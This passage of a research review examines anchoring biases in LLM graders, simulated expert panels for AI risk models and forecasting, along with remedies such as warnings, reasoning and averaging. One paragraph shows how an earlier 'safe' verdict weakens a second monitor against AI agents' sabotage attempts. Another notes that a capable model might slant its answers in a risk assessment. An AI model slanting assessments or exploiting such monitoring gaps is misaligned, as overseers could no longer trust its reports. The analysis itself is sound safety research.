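If graders treated the earlier score as an ordinary anchor, a score of 1.0 should pull the new grade down much further than a score of 3.9 would. The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1's grades for one piece of creative writing that had shown a large effect. The average grade was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with the full metadata. Without metadata, the probability that the grade would begin with "5" was 93%. Adding the metadata made "4" the first digit with a probability of almost 100%, whether the earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9.

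The most likely explanation is that all four scores showed the text had already failed once, since they were below the pass mark of 4 in the grading instructions. A grader that reacts to the failure has little reason to distinguish a bad failure from a narrow one. The revision notice may also have suggested an earlier failure, which would explain why it slightly lowered the grade by itself. Part of the effect may also have come from the attempt number in the metadata, which showed that this was the third or fourth try. A control prompt with an irrelevant number in the same place would help separate these causes, but the experiment didn't include one.

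The evidence that the size of the earlier score hardly matters is thin, though. Every grade from 4.0 to 4.9 begins with the same digit, so the digit probabilities can't reveal differences within that range. Size clearly mattered on the one other summary studied in the same detail, where GPT-4.1's grade rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. The precision formula for anchoring predicts the average result on that summary quite well. With a weight of 0.27 on the earlier score, a grade of 4.25 without metadata should fall to 3.77 when the earlier scores average 2.48, and the actual average was 3.82. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to have anchored in the ordinary way on this summary, though on the first text it seems to have responded only to the fact of failure.

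Scores may also have fallen because texts graded near 5 have more room to fall than to rise. This can't explain the whole drop, since the grade also fell in 50 of the 60 model-text pairs whose average grade without metadata was between 3.0 and 4.5.

### Missed corrections and new mistakes

The researchers couldn't tell whether the graders became less accurate on the 20 texts, because there were no correct grades to compare with. They therefore ran GPT-4.1 on 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting from the approved campaign, or prohibited. An older classifier, Llama-3-8B, had got about half of them right.

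Of the 222 messages that the classifier had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 labeled 48 (21.6%) correctly when it saw no earlier verdict and 25 (11.3%) when the metadata included the classifier's wrong label, a 48% drop. The revision notice alone made almost no difference, which suggests that the label caused most of the drop.

For the other 219 messages, the researchers replaced the classifier's correct label with a wrong one. GPT-4.1 had labelled 167 of these correctly by itself. With the false label in the prompt, it switched to that label on 17 of the 167 (10%).

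These results don't show that a company would lose accuracy by passing the classifier's labels on to GPT-4.1. Without labels, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 of the 441 messages, and the classifier was right on 219. Someone with two equally accurate sources should give weight to both. In real use, about half the labels GPT-4.1 saw would be correct, but the experiment didn't test how much correct labels help. They would need to fix only 23 of GPT-4.1's 52 errors on the messages the classifier got right to make up for the corrections lost on the messages it got wrong.

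For safety work, the lost corrections may matter more than overall accuracy, because a second check is meant to catch what the first one missed. Suppose a first monitor misses 20% of an AI agent's sabotage attempts, and a second monitor, working alone, would catch 80% of those. Then 4% of the attempts get past both. If the second monitor is shown the first one's "safe" verdict and this halves its success rate, as the wrong labels did for GPT-4.1, it catches only 40% of what the first one missed, and 12% of the attempts get past both.

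### Telling a reviewer how many errors to find

A prompt can also anchor a reviewer by stating how many problems there are. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested this with 123 short passages from student essays, each containing three to seven known language errors. Yang asked six models to find the errors, either giving them no hint, telling them that the passage contained errors, or telling them that it contained "exactly" a certain number. The stated number was correct, two too high or two too low.

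Raising the error count stated in the prompt by four, from the low number to the high one, led GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to report 3.3 to 3.7 more errors, an anchoring index of 0.82 to 0.94. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported only 0.1 to 0.2 more. The Gemini models still missed two or three errors per passage regardless of the count in the prompt, so their smaller shift doesn't make them better reviewers.

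The extra errors were sometimes imaginary. In a passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one without a hint. When the prompt said there were six, it reported that one and five false ones, including four nonexistent stray spaces. A low number in the prompt can leave real errors unreported. In another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported eleven without a hint and only two when the prompt said there were two.

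This is a particular problem for benchmarks that score a reviewer by its count. If a text has $N$ errors and the model reports $R$, Yang's count score is

$$\frac{2\min(R,N)}{R+N}$$

The count score is 1 whenever the two numbers match, even if every reported error is false. Stating the correct number raised GPT-5.4's count score from 0.58 to 0.99, while a separate score for locating and correcting the errors stayed at 0.20. In a second test on 83 of the passages, all six models' count scores rose by an average of 0.22, and the quality of their corrections rose by an average of 0.04.

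These models may have been following instructions rather than anchoring. A user who writes "exactly six errors" in a prompt is claiming that there are six, and a cooperative assistant could try to find that many. Yang doesn't try to separate the two explanations, but the practical risk is the same. If a developer asks a model to find "the two vulnerabilities" in a program that has five, the model may stop at two.

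### What carries over to safety grading

Neither experiment used a safety rubric. The compliance data come closest, since one label covers prohibited content, and they show that an earlier verdict can affect a decision about whether to allow something. It is reasonable to expect similar effects when a grader sees an earlier harmfulness score or a note that a previous audit found one problem, though their size could be quite different. In the main experiment, the average score fell by only 0.05 on code review, the task most like a security audit, compared with about 0.3 on the other three kinds of task.

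The biggest gap is that all the earlier scores were failing ones, chosen because accepted drafts don't normally return for grading. In safety work, a reassuring anchor is more dangerous, such as a high safety score from a previous version of the system. If high scores raise grades as much as low scores reduced them, a mistaken approval could survive several rounds of review. But high scores might not have a comparable effect, so this needs its own experiment.

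Safety violations are also rarer than the errors in either study, and newer models may respond differently. An earlier grade would probably still affect some newer models, because it is more like Jhang's "reliable" figures than the random ones. Developers can avoid the problem by leaving the earlier grade out of the prompt when the later grader doesn't need it.

### How experts and simulated experts fill in a risk model

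A grader judges something that already exists. A risk model estimates how much harm an AI system could cause. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide a scenario such as a ransomware attack into parts and multiply them:

$$\text{expected annual damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n \times \text{damage per success}$$

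Each $p_i$ is the probability that the attackers complete one step, given that they have completed the previous ones. Analysts first estimate a baseline for every part in a world without useful AI. Then they ask experts how each part would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.

Few records exist for calculating these numbers, so analysts often use the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and makes an estimate alone, with reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, and the experts revise their answers. This may go on for several rounds. Working alone at first is supposed to stop the experts from copying each other, and anonymity is supposed to stop them from deferring to the most senior person. A study with three rounds takes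 three or four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz (2026) in *Scalable Delphi*, while a simulated expert panel takes minutes.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), a report by the research organisation SaferAI and its collaborators, makes the most detailed use of both human and simulated expert panels. It models nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts worked on one of them, ransomware against small companies, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The ransomware model had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert made about 50 estimates per round. For the simulated panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five security experts with different backgrounds. The simulated experts made only one round of estimates, because a second hadn't noticeably improved the results in early tests.

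The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also disagreed less with each other than the humans did. They sometimes estimated a smaller effect for a more capable AI system, which is inconsistent because, according to the prompt, that system could also do all the easier tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that the humans avoided this partly because they saw all five tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to make each estimate higher than the last.

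### Accurate on benchmarks, too sure of the range

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts against known answers, using three cybersecurity benchmarks with published success rates for 10 to 23 AI systems. In each test, they hid one result and showed a panel of five personas the others, along with descriptions of the systems. The personas then estimated the hidden result.

For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the panel's average correlated with the true figure at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results. Memory doesn't seem to explain this accuracy, since two of the benchmarks came out after the models' training data ended. On the third, the models' errors were about three to four times as large when they had to recall the scores without the other results.

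The personas' uncertainty ranges were much less reliable. Each persona gave a lowest and highest plausible value, and the true value fell between them in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz caution that these ranges were not meant as exact confidence intervals, and a risk model that treats them that way will understate the chance of a very bad outcome.

Predicting how well an AI system will do on a test is also much easier than predicting how often criminals will succeed with its help. The panel could compare the hidden system with similar ones whose scores it could see, but no measured success rates exist for future ransomware gangs.

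### The anchors in a simulated panel

The first anchor is usually in the question. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot in which human experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with an AI system's help. They saw a baseline of 25% without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. Lorenz and Fritz gave their simulated experts the same baseline. The prompt in the SaferAI methodology also tells the model to check the ratio of its estimate to the baseline before giving a final answer. This may catch careless mistakes, but it also makes the model consider the anchor again just before it answers.

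In the benchmark tests, the other systems' scores are anchors too. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the systems' names and descriptions, the correlation between the models' estimates and the true scores became negative on two of the three benchmarks. This is as expected if the estimates were close to the average of the visible scores, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest. Staying near that average is sensible without other information. When the names were restored, the estimates moved away from the average in the right direction, so the models weren't just copying the visible scores.

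A panel member's own earlier answers may also influence later ones. Lorenz and Fritz kept each simulated expert in the same conversation across questions, to match the human studies. In the pilot, the tasks always went from easiest to hardest, and some of the human experts said afterwards that they felt an urge to raise their estimate each time.

The summary between rounds is perhaps the strongest anchor. In the pilot, one expert put the probability for a hard task at 40%, saw colleagues' estimates of 55% and 60%, and changed to 55%. The two discussion groups had the same baseline, but their conclusions differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Some of this is how Delphi should work, since people also heard each other's arguments.

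Lorenz and Fritz give a clear example of a simulated expert abandoning a correct reading after seeing the panel's mean. The experts had to estimate the average ransom after a successful attack. Their briefing gave an average payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that the victim pays. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay, but its wording was ambiguous. Four of the five Claude Opus 4.1 personas multiplied the two figures to get $165,000 and answered $170,000 to $180,000 for the least capable AI system. The fifth started from $550,000, as intended, and answered $575,000. After seeing a summary with a mean of $254,000, it described itself as an outlier and cut its estimate to $275,000, moving 93% of the way to the panel's mean. The GPT-5.1 persona in the same position kept its answer and explained that the others had probably mixed up two quantities.

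When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten personas gave first estimates within 6% of $550,000. The original answers show that a simulated expert's estimate can be little more than its starting figure plus a small percentage, so nearly all of any error in the starting figure ends up in the estimate. This isn't anchoring bias in the usual sense, because the original starting figure, $165,000, is sensible for a different question.

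Neither *Scalable Delphi* nor the December 2025 report describes a test that randomised any of these anchors. Lorenz and Fritz removed information and reworded the ransom question, but they didn't compare high and low versions of a baseline or a panel summary. In the closest check, Murray and colleagues replaced three estimates in a risk model with false values and sent it to a human expert, who knew that some values might be false. The expert's comments were closer to the original values than to the false ones in all three cases. This is mildly encouraging for human review, but three values are very few, and a reviewer without the warning might be less critical.

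### Why agreement with human experts can't rule out anchoring

When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human group by an average of 5.0 points, much less than the two human groups differed from each other. But the people and the model had all seen the 25% baseline, and comparing their estimates would not reveal anchoring that affected both.

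Suppose the evidence supports an estimate of 60% for an AI system. If human experts give the 25% baseline a weight of 0.4, they answer 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 25 = 46%. If simulated experts give it a weight of 0.5, they answer 42.5%. Both answers are too low, by 14 and 17.5 points, but they differ by only 3.5 points, so each appears to strongly support the other.

Correlations have a similar weakness, because they wouldn't change if a panel moved every estimate the same fraction of the way towards a fixed baseline. This isn't a problem for the benchmark tests, because Lorenz and Fritz also measured the errors in percentage points and found that they were small. But no one knows the true probability that a real attack succeeds, so no one can calculate the error in an estimate of it.

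Murray and colleagues accept that two methods can agree and both be wrong. The same limitation applies to their consistency check, in which estimates from two benchmarks were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. The estimates would also be close if both were pulled strongly towards a shared baseline.

Randomising the baseline would not cleanly test for anchoring either. If criminals already succeed 40% of the time without AI, rather than 25%, their success rate with AI should probably be higher too, so an estimate that rises with the baseline may be correct. A better test would use benchmark questions with known answers, randomly raise or lower the mean in the panel summary, and measure how far the simulated experts' estimates follow it. Past errors can be used to calculate how much weight a real summary should get, as with a market price. The test would be cheap, since all the experiments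 that Lorenz and Fritz report cost about $530.

### How a small pull grows in a risk model

Small biases in the same direction become much more serious when probabilities are multiplied. The shipping company should buy backup capacity if the yearly risk of a long port closure is above 12%. Suppose an attack has to get through five steps, each with a 40% chance of success, and attackers try ten times a year. A single attempt succeeds with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1.0%. The chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 9.8%, which is below the threshold, so the company shouldn't buy the backup.

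Suppose the prompt for each step contains an irrelevant figure of 60%, and the model moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards it. Each estimate rises from 40% to 44%, which few reviewers would question. But 0.44⁵ is about 1.6%, so the yearly risk comes to 15.3% and the company buys a backup it doesn't need.

In general, if every one of $n$ factors is too high by a fraction $\varepsilon$, the product is too high by a factor of

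$$(1+\varepsilon)^n$$

If each factor is overestimated by 10%, the product of five factors is 1.61 times its correct value, and the product of ten is 2.59 times. Independent errors do much less harm because some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. Five independent errors of about 10% typically change the product by about 22%. Errors from an anchor in every prompt, or from a tendency the model shows on every question, don't cancel in this way, however many personas share them.

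A language model that anchors on the baseline in a risk model will usually underestimate the danger. The baseline describes attackers without AI, so it tends to be lower than the right answer for attackers with AI. If anchoring makes each of five probabilities 10% too low, their product is 41% too low.

Some results fit this pattern. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 panel gave lower estimates than the human experts for quantities and for the total increase in risk, where the gap was in places more than a factor of ten. Two factors that are each 70% too low would produce a gap of that size. The models' low ratings in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* also fit. But these gaps don't prove that the baseline kept the models' estimates down, as the humans may have been too pessimistic. Not every model stays close to the baseline, either. In a replication of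 the ransomware study, the baseline was 10 groups of attackers. For attackers with the most capable AI system, GPT-5.1 estimated 27 groups, the human experts estimated 30 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated 175.

If small errors grow like this, it might be better to ask for the total risk directly. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post about this work, suggested that experts would do better if someone described the AI system and asked them to estimate its yearly damage. Krys, who worked on the SaferAI models, replied that in the team's experience detailed questions worked better. Both could be right about different errors. Narrow questions are easier to answer and for someone else to check, but a risk model needs many of them, and a shared bias enters the result once for each. Asking both ways would at least reveal a large discrepancy.

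### The case for and against simulated experts

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods. The main argument for simulated experts was that very few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, their time is expensive, and a full set of risk models needs thousands of estimates. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its study, and nine took part. The workshop's participants also saw promise in the high correlations with human estimates and benchmark results.

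There are several objections to using simulated experts in safety assessment. A simulated expert's opinions depend on its training data, which may cover some threats much better than others. Its estimates can be consistent and point in the right direction without being accurate. Using a language model to judge how dangerous language models are is also circular. A more capable model might recognise what the assessment is for and slant its answers. Policymakers may not accept a safety limit based on simulated opinions, even if those are as good as human ones. Jackson and colleagues conclude that simulated experts shouldn't be excluded, but that they need much more validation and should work alongside people.

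Human review offers only limited protection against anchoring. For the December 2025 report, one expert checked all the simulated estimates of AI's effects for implausible values. But a reviewer who starts from the model's number also has an anchor, and an estimate that anchoring moved from 40% to 44% would still be plausible. It would be safer for people to estimate a random sample of the factors before seeing the model's answers.

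How much these biases matter depends on what the risk model is for. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different estimates of the damage and still rank the same defence as the most useful. A bias that multiplies every scenario's risk by the same amount doesn't change the ranking of defences, though it can easily push an estimate across a fixed safety threshold. But a bias in the estimate for each step inflates some scenarios more than others, because they have different numbers of steps. If the estimate for each step is 10% too high, an attack with three steps looks 1.3 times as risky as it is, and one with ten steps looks 2.6 times as risky. A company that ranked its defences by these estimates would spend too much on preventing long, complicated attacks and too little on preventing simple ones.

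## Do instructions, longer reasoning or repeated estimates remove the bias?

None of the instructions, reasoning methods or averaging schemes that researchers have tried reliably removes these biases. Several help one model or improve one measure but have no effect or do harm on others. Leaving an irrelevant number out of the prompt does prevent it from biasing the forecast, but someone first has to recognise that it is irrelevant, and removing an informative number makes forecasts worse.

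### Warning the model

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt that tells the model about the bias. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulated haggling over 161 items from a dataset of online bargaining, with one copy of a model as the seller and another as the buyer. In some runs the seller's prompt told it to open above its target price, and in others the buyer's prompt also disclosed this tactic. The table gives the buyer's average result, where 1 means it paid its target price and 0 means it paid the most that the researchers assumed it would accept.

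| Model | Ordinary seller | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 | 49% |

The warning helped every buyer but recovered less than half of the loss. It may have corrected more of the anchoring than these figures suggest, because anchoring probably didn't cause the whole loss. A seller told to open high may also concede less later, which would cost even a perfectly rational buyer money.

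Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 in its system prompt that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and told it to correct for this. The mean estimate fell 3.6 points, from 49.5% to 46.0% after rounding. They compared this drop with the model's Skew of +10 and concluded that the warning removed about a third of the bias.

This comparison mixes two quantities. Skew adds together the errors on both answers, so if both fell by 3.6 points, Skew would fall by 7.2. If the model instead followed the warning, lowering its answers for success as much as it raised those for failure, Skew wouldn't change. GPT-5.4 gives too much probability to whichever outcome it is asked about, so a warning about optimism probably targets the wrong error.

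For graders, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested a blunter warning, which told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notices. On the one summary in this test, this metadata lowered the average grade by 0.43 without the warning and by 0.46 with it. But the warning did remove the effect of the earlier score's size, which had raised the grade by 0.27 for each extra point. The warning seems to have removed ordinary anchoring but not the reaction to the text having already failed once, which a comparison of only high and low earlier scores would have missed.

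The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 checked marketing messages for compliance. The table shows how many of the 441 messages GPT-4.1 got right, combining those that an older classifier had labelled correctly with those it had mislabelled.

| Prompt | Correct with no earlier label | Correct with a wrong earlier label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 215 | 175 | −40 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 231 | 187 | −44 |
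| Warning | 229 | 213 | −16 |

On the 219 messages the classifier got right, accuracy with the warning was 74.4% whether or not the prompt contained a false label. On the other 222, GPT-4.1 still made 16 fewer corrections when it saw the false label. The warning also improved results without a label, so each row needs its own control. Comparing the 213 with the warning and a false label to the 215 with the ordinary prompt and no label would wrongly suggest that the warning removed almost all of the effect.

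### Longer reasoning

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun tested four prompts meant to reduce anchoring in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and none helped much. The prompts asked the models to reason step by step, to state general principles first, to reflect on a draft answer, or to ignore the anchor, which in all 12 questions was a prediction from a supposed expert. The published averages imply an anchoring index for GPT-4o of about 0.78 with the ordinary prompt, 0.89 with step-by-step reasoning, 0.85 with principles, 0.80 with reflection and 0.88 with the instruction to ignore the expert.

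In the grader study, metadata lowered the summary's grade by 0.43 without step-by-step reasoning and by 0.63 with it. Reasoning also used 18% more tokens. The drop grew because reasoning raised the grade without metadata from 4.25 to 4.46, while the grade with metadata stayed at 3.82. So reasoning didn't help the model recover from the anchor.

Models trained to reason at length seem less prone to anchoring. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 showed obvious anchoring on 22% and 25% of all questions, the lowest shares among the eleven models. GPT-4o's share was only slightly higher, at 27%. Takenami and colleagues found that the reasoning models o1 and QwQ were less susceptible to anchoring as buyers when the seller stayed the same.

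These results don't necessarily conflict with the failures, because asking an older model to write out some steps is different from training a model to check and revise its work. But the reasoning models also differ from the others in size and training data, and may recall more of the answers. Comparing one model at different levels of effort avoids these differences. In Jhang's experiment, random numbers had little effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash at either level, but its index for the "reliable" ones fell from 0.22 at low effort to 0.01 at high effort, although the intervals overlap slightly. The "reliable" numbers were all wrong, so relying on them less was an improvement, but on a forecasting question the same tendency could lead a model to give too little weight to a good market price.

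The SynAnchors study also tried several prompts on two small models. The most promising prompt had the model set out a standard for its answer before answering. It cut the share of comparison questions showing obvious anchoring from 38% to 19% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 43% to 35% for Qwen2.5-7B. On slot-machine questions, the share rose from 29% to 33% for Llama and from 35% to 50% for Qwen, though more erratic answers could explain those increases. Telling the models to think carefully, or giving them a second turn to improve their answers, slightly raised the overall share of questions showing obvious anchoring for both models.

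### Prompts written for forecasting

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) reported the most direct test on forecasting in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave four models 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024 and compared 37 additions to the prompt with a plain request for a probability. A negative number in the table means a better Brier score.

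| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Ask in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Warn against anchoring | +0.001 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 |

Only the two harmful changes at the bottom were statistically significant in the main analysis. A simpler analysis that did not account for repeated questions and models also found significant gains from the two base-rate prompts at the top.

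The researchers hadn't put an anchor in the prompt, so the warning against anchoring had little bias to correct, and the result doesn't show that the warning would fail if there were an anchor. The warning may also have made the model less decisive. Forecasts with the warning were 11.9 points from 50% on average, compared with 13.4 for the plain prompt, and were closer to 50% than with any other addition.

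The second prompt in the table deliberately creates an anchor by telling the model to start from a base rate and adjust. This is a natural remedy for availability bias because it directs attention away from vivid examples. The approach is sensible if the base rate describes the right class of events, but the model has to supply the base rate itself and may pick the wrong one. The prompt lowered the average forecast from 45.3% to 42.8%.

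Bayesian reasoning is the correct way to combine a base rate with evidence, but the prompt asking for it failed. A model can follow the procedure and still generate poor inputs. Forecasts made with this prompt were on average 19.9 points from 50%, further than with any other prompt, which suggests that the calculations made the models overconfident.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts, including combinations of the better short ones, and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. None of the prompts reliably improved accuracy, and one written by superforecasters worsened the Brier score by 0.023. Reasoning didn't give o1 an advantage either. It scored 0.216, slightly worse than GPT-4o's 0.208. These models are all old now, and newer ones may do better with the same instructions.

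### Averaging several estimates

Averaging removes random error but not a bias that every estimate shares. Suppose each estimate is too high by $b$ because of an anchor, and also has an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of the average of $n$ estimates is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

In the port example, suppose the evidence supports a risk of 15%, but an irrelevant 60% in the prompt has a weight of 0.2. The estimates then centre on 24%, so $b$ is 9 points. If the random error is typically 6 points, a single estimate has a typical total error of 10.8 points. Averaging ten estimates reduces this to 9.2, and averaging a thousand only to 9.0. The forecast becomes stable at about 24%, which might make a user trust it more.

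Several estimates from one response are even less useful, because the model generates the later ones with the earlier ones in its context. If the random errors in five estimates have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the estimates reduces the variance by only 16%.

Jhang tested this kind of request by asking models for five estimates with weights and taking the weighted average. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol gave estimates between 0.5% and 5% for a statement about a birdwatcher, with a weighted average of 1.925%. When asked directly in a separate run, it answered 2%.

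With random anchors, Qwen3-8B's anchoring index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 when the model was asked for five estimates, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. Neither change is good evidence of a real effect, because both models' original indices were extremely uncertain and Jhang did not formally test the changes.

In the clearest formal result, asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 points. Each prompt included a statement that the outcome had happened before the question of how likely it was, so the right answer was close to 100%. Asking for five estimates reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error on the same questions by 4.2 points, so the effect depends on the model.

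In a later experiment, asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 points. The request apparently changed the estimates themselves, because the results differed by less than 0.1 points whether Jhang used the weights or took a simple average of the same estimates.

The order of the answers may matter too. In a pilot with only four problems, GPT-4o-mini had an average error of 10.9 points when it answered directly and 19.3 when it listed five estimates freely. The error fell to 7.3 when it committed to one estimate before listing five in ascending order. In another pilot, random anchors shifted estimates by 3.3 points on the usual scale of 0 to 100, but by only 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 13. But in a later preregistered experiment, smaller scales increased errors on probability problems, even though the models repeated numbers from the prompt less often.

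### Giving the model a more balanced prompt

Showing a model a low anchor alongside a high one might offset the bias. Lou and Sun gave GPT-4 both expert predictions at once. It estimated the temperature at a beer festival in Ottawa at 68°F with neither prediction, about 61°F or 76°F with one, depending on which one it was given, and 68.5°F with both.

Giving GPT-4 both predictions worked on the eight questions where they lay on either side of its original answer. On the other four, its answer stayed well away from the original. In one case, GPT-4 answered 6 without the predictions, 9 or 11.7 with one of them, and 10 with both. To choose anchors that cancel out, a developer would need to know roughly what the model would say without them, and could then just use that answer.

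A developer could also average the answers from separate runs with high and low anchors. In the port example, the model answered 12% after an anchor of 5% and 23% after one of 60%. The average, 17.5%, is closer to the control answer of 15% than the 23% answer was, but it is still too high because the high anchor was further from 15% than the low one.

Averaging the answers to a question and its negation can cancel overclaiming, but it doesn't remove an anchor's effect. If the irrelevant 60% appears in both port prompts, the estimate for a closure might rise from 15% to 24%, and the estimate for no closure might fall from 85% to 80%, which implies a 20% risk of closure. The average is then 22%, still 7 points too high. The two answers add up to 104%, so a consistency check might not raise much concern.

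A program can forecast from each news article separately, and once without any article, then take the median. Lu and Zhang used this method to improve their basic Qwen forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, which was still worse than its score with no news.

The method prevents a model from counting repeated stories as new evidence. In the earlier strike example, where five outlets carry the same report of failed talks, each separate forecast is 26%, so the median is correctly 26%. If the five articles instead describe five independent warning signs, each strong enough to double the odds, the right answer is 85%, but the median is still 26% because it doesn't combine the evidence from different articles.

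Taking the median of separate forecasts also protects better against one misleading article than against several. In Lu and Zhang's tests, one fabricated article raised the average probability by 13 points for the basic forecaster, but by only 3 points when they used the median. Five fabricated articles raised it by 13 points even with the median, because they were often most of the evidence. Restricting the search to the 2,000 most common publishers blocked fabricated articles from obscure sites without hurting accuracy on genuine news, but it gave no protection when the fabricated articles carried the names of approved publishers.

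### Withholding a number or telling the model to ignore it

Telling a model to ignore a number gives it a different task from withholding the number. A model that never sees the number simply answers, while a model told to ignore it has to work out what it would have answered without it, and it can't look that up. A warning may indicate which way to correct the answer, but not by how much. Jhang cites Christian and Mazor (2026), who draw the same distinction for discrimination and for telling users what they want to hear.

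Even when models are told to disregard information, their estimates can be off in either direction. Lou and Sun's instructions had no useful effect. In Li, Wang and colleagues' experiment, telling models to forget what happened after 2022 closed only about half of the gap. In Jhang's hindsight test, models learned the outcome of an everyday situation and then estimated how likely it had been from the situation alone. Removing the instruction to set the outcome aside raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates by 3.9 points, so the instruction affected its answers. But with the instruction, Sonnet, GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave lower probabilities on average than when they hadn't known the outcome. Jhang doesn't identify the cause, but overcorrection is plausible.

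Leaving out an irrelevant number is therefore safer than any instruction, and *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* recommends leaving out earlier scores that a grader doesn't need. But some information can't be left out. A buyer has to hear the seller's price, and a forecaster that never reads the news will miss important events.

Withholding an informative number can also add far more error than the bias would. In the earlier example, giving a market price the right weight reduced a forecaster's typical error from 20 points to 8.9. A developer can keep this benefit by combining the price with the forecast afterwards, but there is no formula for adding a friend's remark or a news report about a strike, because someone has to interpret them.

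A developer can test doubtful items like these by running the question several times with the item and several times without it. If the port forecast is 14% in one case and 10% in the other, the company's decision at a 12% threshold depends on that item, and a person should check whether it deserves so much influence.

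## Can the biases be trained out?

Training can teach a model to ignore a misleading cue, and part of the effect carries over to cues it wasn't trained on. Training on the outcomes of real events makes forecasts more accurate, but no published test appears to show whether it also reduces anchoring. In theory, such training should stop a model from anchoring on a number only if similar numbers didn't help predict outcomes in the training data.

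### What ordinary post-training does

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, and as a side effect it changes how the model estimates probabilities. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models with their chat versions. The table gives each model's Skew, which is zero if the probabilities it gives for success and failure add up to 100%.

| Model | Skew, base | Skew, chat | Closer to zero? |
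|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | Yes |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | No |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | No |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | Yes |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | No |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | No |
| Gemma-2-2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | No |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | Yes |

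Post-training lowered the Skew in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. It didn't make the models more coherent overall, since six of the eleven ended up with a Skew further from zero and the average distance from zero rose from 11.8 to 13.6 points.

Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training sets the sign of the bias. This fits the Llama models better than the Qwen models, three of which kept the sign they had before post-training. The eleven pairs are also weaker evidence than eleven independent pairs would be, because models from one developer probably share much of their post-training. The two larger Llama base models gave a readable answer only about 60% of the time. The comparison also doesn't identify which part of post-training is responsible.

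### Do the biases come from pretraining?

*Instructed to Bias* (2023) found stronger cognitive biases in models after instruction tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns from examples of requests and good responses. It did not settle whether this stage creates the biases or only brings out something already present. To test this, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's. They repeated each combination three times with different random seeds and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Thirty of these came from the suite by Malberg and colleagues, which includes anchoring, availability and framing.

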